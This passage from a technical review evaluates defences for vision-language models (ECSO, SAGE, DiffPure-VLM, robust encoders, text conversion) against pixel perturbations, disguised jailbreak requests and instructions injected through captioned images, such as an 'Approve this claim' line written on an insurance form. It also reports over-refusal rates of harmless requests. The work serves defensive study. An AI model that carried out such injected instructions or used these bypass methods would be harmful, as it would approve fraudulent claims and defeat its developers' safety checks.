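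Huang and colleagues perturbed 1,200 videos to stop a captioner, Video-LLaMA, from writing anything, and succeeded on every video. When they saved the videos as MP4 files, which alters the pixel values slightly, Video-LLaMA captioned all of them again. Another captioner, Video-LLaVA, captioned every perturbed video even without this step.

A developer who re-encodes every upload and keeps the captioner's identity secret would therefore have stopped this perturbation. Those measures are useful against attackers who reuse a perturbation made for another system. However, this perturbation wasn't designed to survive re-encoding or to work on a second captioner. Attackers eventually defeated JPEG compression as a defence for image classifiers by planning for it, and the same could happen with video re-encoding. The perturbation was also designed to produce an empty caption, which a system can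 easily detect, so the result doesn't show whether perturbations that produce false captions carry over to another captioner any better.

The web-agent results show that transfer is possible. The attackers never had GPT-4o's weights, but 38% of its captions still carried their message. The zero in the video study therefore applies only to one kind of perturbation and two captioners.

### Misleading the model with accurate captions

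An attacker may not need to fool the converter. In *VisualMontage*, Hu, Wei and colleagues (2026) combined real, unaltered images with accurate captions in sequences that suggest a false story. For example, a sequence that shows residents waiting and then a rescue boat leaving, but omits the evacuation in between, may suggest that the crew abandoned the residents. Across 544 cases, the six commercial models accepted the false claim 61.9% of the time on average, and the six open models 68.7%.

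A perfect captioner would pass such a sequence on faithfully. Text may still weaken the effect, since Hu and colleagues found that images alone misled models more often than sequences that included captions. But the attacker supplied those captions, so the result is weak evidence of how an automatic captioner would perform.

### A retest of ECSO

ECSO, the defence that captions an image after the model flags its own answer, did well in its original tests on requests with images. *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, August 2026) retested it on five commercial models using harmful text requests disguised as programming or logic problems, with 100 requests for each combination of model and disguise.

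Without an image, ECSO had almost no effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave harmful answers to 83% of the requests disguised as programming problems, both with ECSO and without it. When Zhang and colleagues attached an irrelevant image to the same requests, the rate with ECSO fell to 10%. For GPT-4o mini with ECSO, the image lowered the rate from 68% to 4% on programming problems and from 62% to 4% on logic problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest meaningful improvement, from 56% to 41% on logic problems. Its rate on programming problems was already near zero because the provider's filter blocked most of them.

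Without ECSO, the image had little effect on disguised requests. Its content hardly mattered either, since a blank white picture and a photo of a rabbit worked about as well as the first image. Zhang and colleagues also found the effect in three open models run without any outside filter, although it was much weaker in one.

A caption of a blank picture contains nothing that could expose a disguised request, so better captions can't explain the improvement. Zhang and colleagues suggest that ECSO runs its safety check only if an image is present. They call this a hypothesis because they can't inspect the commercial systems. But ECSO's steps run outside the model, so logging which ones run with and without an image would test the hypothesis directly. If Zhang and colleagues are right, the benefit comes from checking the first answer and writing a second one. That would fit the earlier finding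 that most of ECSO's gain remained even when the model kept the image.

Attaching an image to every request isn't a practical fix because the models then refuse far more harmless requests. The table shows the percentage of 100 harmless requests that each model refused.

| Model | Text only | With an irrelevant image | With the image and ECSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4 | 20 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22 | 79 | 81 |
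| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 | 21 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11 | 78 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 62 | 63 |

Nearly all of the increase comes from the image, not ECSO. The images were unrelated to the requests, so these figures don't show how often the models would refuse an ordinary question about a relevant image.

Zhang and colleagues also tried attaching the image only when another model flagged a request as disguised. This kept refusals of harmless requests within a point of the text-only level. The model flagged nearly all the programming problems, so the full benefit remained for those. It flagged only 12% to 16% of the logic problems, and most of the benefit there disappeared.

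In the most direct test of the converter, the attacker chose an image whose caption would include an instruction to comply with the request. On GPT-4o mini, this raised the attack's success rate for programming problems from 6% to 24%, compared with 78% without any defence. These rates represent 3 and 12 successes out of 50 requests, with 95% confidence intervals of about 2% to 16% and 14% to 37%, so the real increase could be much smaller or larger than 18 points. Many of the successes were incomplete code that the automatic judge may have wrongly counted. For logic problems, the rate rose only from 10% to 12%.

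A second attack, through the wording of the request, had almost no effect, and combining the two attacks made the model refuse more often. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the defence isn't trivial to bypass, but they don't claim that it is robust. They tested adaptive attacks on only one model. They didn't test attacks that put the harmful request itself in the attached image, or pixel perturbations against the captioning step.

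### When writing in an image becomes text

Converting images to text also lets a developer apply existing text filters to writing in the images. A filter that only reads text can't inspect a sentence in a photo, but it can inspect a transcript of that sentence.

Zhang and colleagues' results for another defence, SAGE, show how much this could help. SAGE is a prompt with instructions for the model to check each request for harm before answering. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests, disguised as mathematics problems, that succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

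| Form of the request | Without SAGE | With SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 54 | 4 |
| Typed text in an image | 34 | 33 |

SAGE stopped most of the requests in text but almost none of those in images. If a converter transcribed the images perfectly, the success rate with SAGE might fall from 33% to 4%. Without SAGE, the same conversion might raise it from 34% to 54%. These are projections, because Zhang and colleagues didn't transcribe the images before applying SAGE. The gap between text and images was much smaller for other models. With SAGE, the success rate for GPT-4o mini was at most 2% in either form.

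A text filter that searches for particular words will miss an offensive caption that uses slang instead, as Parekh demonstrated with BLIP's captions.

The larger risk, as the tests of Pictionary suggested, is that the model follows the transcribed words as an instruction. In the web-agent study, attacks through the listing's text succeeded four times as often as attacks through an uncaptioned photo. Adding the open captioner closed most of that gap. Wu and colleagues conclude that such a captioner gives an attacker who can only change an image roughly the same power as one who can write text on the page.

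A filter for harmful content may not help here. "Approve this claim" contains no threat, insult or dangerous request, and an insurance employee might legitimately type the same words. They are a problem here because the claimant wrote them. The photo shows the model that the words are part of the form, but a converter that joins all its texts removes that information.

A developer can mark the converted text as untrusted and tell the model to ignore any instructions in it. Wu and colleagues tried a version of this. They separated the page's content from the user's request, and told GPT-4o to ignore adversarial instructions and to trust the picture if the text disagreed with it. The attacks on the captioner succeeded as often as before. Telling the agent to stop as soon as it noticed a contradiction or a suspicious instruction didn't help either.

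## What does each defence cost, and can they be combined?

Training defences require computation before the model is deployed, while text conversion requires it on every query. The two can be compared by counting passes through the model. An ordinary training update takes one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient.

| Defence | Added to each training update | Added to each query |
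|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, dropout, modality dropout | Random numbers | Nothing |
| Training on each example with and without its image | Up to one forward and one backward pass | Nothing |
| PGD with K steps | K forward and K backward passes | Nothing |
| Randomized smoothing with 100 samples | Random numbers | 99 forward passes |
| Diffusion purification | Nothing | 50 to 150 passes through a diffusion model |
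| Captioning before the answer | Nothing | One call per image |
| ECSO | Nothing | One call, or three if the model flags its first answer |

An update with K steps of PGD takes about K + 1 times as much compute as an ordinary one. The multiple is approximate because PGD saves some compute by not needing gradients for the weights, but it has to compute gradients back to the pixels, even through a frozen encoder that ordinary tuning would skip during backpropagation.

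Attacks make ΔCLIP's last training stage take five times as much compute. Using small images keeps the total for the whole schedule to about 3.5 times what it would be without attacks, if the compute per image grows with its area.

### Counting ECSO's calls

With ECSO, the model answers and then checks its answer, which takes two calls. If it flags the answer, it also writes a caption and a second answer, which makes four. If it flags a share f of its answers, it averages 2 + 2f calls per query, compared with one for the undefended model.

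LLaVA's false-alarm rate of 1.23% on MMBench gives an average of 2.02 calls, and the highest rate among the five models, 4.59%, gives 2.09. On ordinary traffic, almost all the extra calls therefore come from the self-check. If the model flagged half its answers, the average would rise to three.

The self-check takes less compute than the number of calls suggests, because its output is a single word. Gou and colleagues also found that the models judged their own answers about as well without the image. A developer could therefore leave the image out of the check, which would save 576 visual tokens (24 × 24) for LLaVA-1.5. The user would still have to wait for the check to finish before seeing the first answer.

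### When does training become cheaper?

If F is the one-off cost of training, m the number of additional calls per query and c the price of a call, the two costs are equal after

N = F / (m · c)

queries. The following prices are assumptions, chosen for easy arithmetic:

- One hour on a graphics processor costs $2.
- Ordinary instruction tuning of a model with 7 billion parameters takes 100 such hours.
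- One additional model call costs $0.0005.

Adversarial instruction tuning with three PGD steps would then take about 400 hours and cost $800. This assumes the developer downloads a robust encoder, as Malik and colleagues did, instead of paying for adversarial pretraining.

| Training defence | Per-query defence | Queries until costs are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial tuning, $800 | Captioning first, one additional call | 1,600,000 |
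| Adversarial tuning, $800 | ECSO, 1.23% of answers flagged | 1,560,000 |
| Adversarial tuning, $800 | ECSO, half of answers flagged | 800,000 |
| Noise fine-tuning for three hours, $6 | Captioning first, one additional call | 12,000 |

At 10,000 queries a day, adversarial tuning becomes cheaper than captioning after 160 days. A developer who replaces the model every 90 days would spend $450 on captioning for each model, compared with $800 on tuning. If each captioning call cost ten times as much, tuning would become cheaper after 16 days.

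Text conversion can have a one-off cost too. A system like TAMML trains its own predictor, so it has to convert the training data first. Captioning, summarising and reasoning over PetFinder's 13,453 listings would take about 40,000 calls, or $20 at the assumed price. Each new listing would then need about four calls, including one to match the style of the training text.

These figures cover only computation. The defences protect against different things, and some also make answers on clean inputs worse, which could be a far bigger drawback than the calls.

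### DiffPure-VLM

DiffPure-VLM purifies each image with a diffusion model before passing it to the models that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on Robust-VLGuard. It resizes the image to 256 × 256 pixels, the size the diffusion model accepts, then adds noise equivalent to t diffusion steps and runs t denoising steps.

With few steps, some of the disturbance remains, but it should resemble Gaussian noise, which the fine-tuned model has learned to tolerate. Wang and colleagues recommend t = 100 as a compromise between robustness and speed.

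To test the idea, they subtracted the clean image from the purified one and examined the distribution of the differences. They looked for a close match between the quantiles and a kurtosis between 3 and 6. Kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are and equals 3 for a normal distribution. Purified images often met both conditions when t was between 50 and 150.

However, neither measure accounts for where the differences lie in the picture. Shuffling the differences among the pixels would leave both measures unchanged, so a perturbation could pass this test and still push the image in a harmful direction. A second, more informative test compared the pictures in the image encoder's embedding space, where the purified picture was closer than the attacked one to a clean picture with random noise added.

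The next table shows the percentage of MiniGPT-4's responses that were toxic, with t = 100 wherever diffusion was in use.

| Attack budget | Neither defence | Diffusion alone | Noise fine-tuning alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 53.6 | 37.6 | 47.4 | 15.8 |
| 32/255 | 59.4 | 43.8 | 53.7 | 15.2 |
| 64/255 | 67.2 | 42.1 | 60.2 | 10.6 |

On clean images without diffusion, the rate was 34.8% for the released model and 16.0% for the fine-tuned one. Diffusion alone never brought the released model back to its clean rate, but combining diffusion with fine-tuning brought the rate below 16.0% at every perturbation budget. The number of diffusion steps mattered most at the largest budget, 64/255, where reducing t from 100 to 50 raised the combined rate to 30.3%.

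Much of the gain comes from Robust-VLGuard's safety examples. At 32/255, adding the fine-tuning to diffusion lowered the rate by 28.6 points, but the fine-tuning also lowered it by 18.8 points on clean images. Tolerance of the leftover noise can therefore explain at most about 10 points of the drop.

For LLaVA, noise training may not matter. Wang and colleagues also put the diffusion model in front of a LLaVA fine-tuned on VLGuard, apparently without noise. At 32/255 and t = 50, diffusion lowered this LLaVA's rate from 70.4% to 51.1%, close to its clean rate of 50.3%. It lowered the rate of the version tuned on Robust-VLGuard from 62.5% to 43.9%, close to its clean rate of 43.6%. Diffusion undid the attack about equally well in both, and the remaining difference between them was already present on clean images.

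Diffusion also did better than JailGuard, a defence that makes several altered copies of an image and compares the model's answers across them. JailGuard left these two LLaVA models at 52.1% and 48.9%, and it has to run the vision-language model several times for each query.

### How strong was the attack?

Wang and colleagues report no attack optimised through the diffusion step. An adaptive attacker could try BPDA and EOT here too, so the results support DiffPure-VLM only against an attacker who doesn't know about the purification.

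Even the ordinary attack seems to have been weak at the largest budget. Without diffusion, the fine-tuned InternVL2 gave toxic responses 72.5% of the time at 16/255 but only 57.3% at 64/255. LLaVA's rate also fell, from 62.6% to 57.5%. An attacker with the larger budget could have reused the smaller perturbation, so a better search would have done at least as well at 64/255 as at 16/255.

For InternVL2, the combination with t = 100 gave 28.2%, 33.4% and 35.7% at the three budgets, compared with a clean rate of 29.9%. It didn't fully restore the clean rate under the two stronger attacks, even though the attack at 64/255 was probably weaker than it could have been.

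The effect on usefulness is also unknown, because Wang and colleagues measured helpfulness on clean and noisy images but not on purified ones. InternVL2's encoder takes 448-pixel images, so the system has to enlarge the diffusion model's output. Wang and colleagues warn that this resizing may introduce artefacts that the fine-tuning didn't cover. The problem could be serious, since severe upsampling was the most damaging corruption in the VLM-RobustBench tests on MMBench.

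### Prompt changes on robust models

Changing the prompt adds only a few tokens. Malik and colleagues scored captions under the ensemble attack at 8/255 and found that the warnings and random text that barely helped LLaVA with ordinary CLIP added to the gains of models with a robust encoder.

A likely reason is that a prompt can't restore visual information that an attack has destroyed, but it may help a model use what a robust encoder has preserved. But this doesn't explain why a random string would help. Part of the effect may come from using a prompt the attacker hadn't optimised against. Malik and colleagues say that an attacker who knows the modified prompt could adapt the attack to it.

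### A captioner with a robust encoder

Text conversion's main weakness against pixel attacks is the captioner, so the obvious repair is to build it on an adversarially trained encoder. Malik and colleagues found that such encoders kept LLaVA's captions much closer to human descriptions under attack, but they didn't pass those captions to a second model that had to make a decision from them. None of the studies of robust encoders or text conversion measured how often the complete system would still approve a false insurance claim.

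A robust encoder wouldn't restore details that a caption omits. It also wouldn't stop an attacker from writing a legible instruction on the form, and an encoder that recognises text well could help the captioner copy that instruction accurately.

Malik and colleagues gave LLaVA a robust encoder and an ordinary one together, to see whether the pair would provide both good captions and robustness. The table shows caption scores on COCO under the single attack. They fine-tuned these models fully instead of with LoRA, so the scores differ slightly from those of the single-encoder models above.

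| Encoders | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 126.5 | 12.4 | 8.4 |
| AdvXL-G | 110.4 | 93.2 | 75.6 |
| AdvXL-G and ordinary CLIP | 125.9 | 18.1 | 10.9 |
| AdvXL-G and AdvXL-H | 108.9 | 94.4 | 77.1 |

The pair that included ordinary CLIP performed as well as CLIP on clean inputs but was nearly as vulnerable to attack. The language model had learned to use features from both encoders, so an attacker only had to corrupt CLIP's. Malik and colleagues conclude that the weakest encoder limits the robustness of the whole model.

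### Keeping the image and adding the caption

A system can also give the language model both the image and its caption. This addresses the information loss, because the caption no longer has to carry every detail. If the captioner works from the image alone, the two together contain exactly as much information about the answer as the image does:

I(X, T; Y) = I(X; Y)

When a model receives both an image and its caption, an attacker can influence the answer through either one. Results were worse when LLaVA kept the image alongside ECSO's caption in Gou and colleagues' experiments, and when the agent received captions with its screenshot in the web-agent study. Accurate text from another source helped against the web-agent attack, so combining images and text could work when, for example, a seller's photo comes with an independent inspection report. None of these experiments tested whether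 a caption helps a model answer correctly when its image is noisy.

A better use of two models might be to compare them. Malik and colleagues found that attacks carried over poorly between families of encoders. Perturbations of 8/255 made against LLaVA with ordinary CLIP cut its COCO score to 2.0, but LLaVA with AdvXL-G still scored 109.8, almost its clean score. Attacks made against FARE⁴ carried over better to ordinary CLIP, the encoder FARE⁴ was trained from, and cut the score with ordinary CLIP to 44.9.

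A captioner from a different family would therefore probably disagree with the main model about an altered photo, and the system could then send the case to a person. To avoid this, the attacker would have to make both models give the same false description. That is harder than corrupting one of two encoders that feed a single model, but an attack optimised against both models at once remains untested.

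### Using conversion to produce training data

ECSO's extra model calls can also be made once, to create training data, instead of on every query. Gou and colleagues ran ECSO on the requests in VLGuard, a dataset of 3,000 request-answer pairs, and kept only ECSO's final answers. They then fine-tuned LLaVA on these answers together with ordinary training data. The fine-tuned model receives the image and answers in one call.

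On MM-SafetyBench's pictures with phrases, this model was safer than one trained on VLGuard's original, human-checked answers. In most categories it was less safe than LLaVA with ECSO running on every query. Even if the model had flagged all its first answers, producing the data would have taken 12,000 calls, or $6 at the price assumed above.

This addresses visible harmful content and the cost of removing it, but there is no reason to expect it to protect against pixel attacks. In the DiffPure-VLM tests, a LLaVA model tuned on VLGuard's original answers remained vulnerable to these attacks.

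### The four disturbances and the defences

In the last table, "supported" means an experiment found a benefit, "contradicted" means an experiment found little benefit or a loss, and "untested" means there is no direct test. A cell has two marks if the result depends on the type of disturbance.

| Defence | Random corruption | Missing input | Bounded pixel attack | Misleading visible content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
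| Gaussian noise training | Supported for noise and some blurs; contradicted for fog and low contrast | Untested against the same model without noise training | Contradicted: little gain at 32/255 | Untested |
| Modality dropout or joint training | Untested | Supported, usually with some loss on complete inputs | Untested | Untested |
| Adversarial training | Supported for noise and some blurs; contradicted for fog | Untested against the same model without PGD | Supported, most strongly with adversarial pretraining on images and captions | Supported for harmful requests typed in images; untested for injected instructions |
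| Diffusion purification alone | Contradicted for Gaussian noise on MiniGPT-4 | Untested | Supported without an adaptive attacker | Untested |
| DiffPure-VLM | Untested | Untested | Supported without an adaptive attacker | Untested |
| Text conversion | Supported on PetFinder with a language model's summary and adversarial prompting; contradicted for Korean speech in noise | Supported on PetFinder with a summary; contradicted for bare captions and templates | Contradicted when the attacker targets the captioner | Supported for harmful requests; untested for the same injected instruction as image and transcript |
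| Captioner with a robust encoder | Untested | Untested | Supported for the captions; untested for the final decision | Untested |
| Image kept, caption added | Untested | Untested | Contradicted for web agents when the caption comes from the attacked image | Supported for harmful requests, but less than with the image removed |
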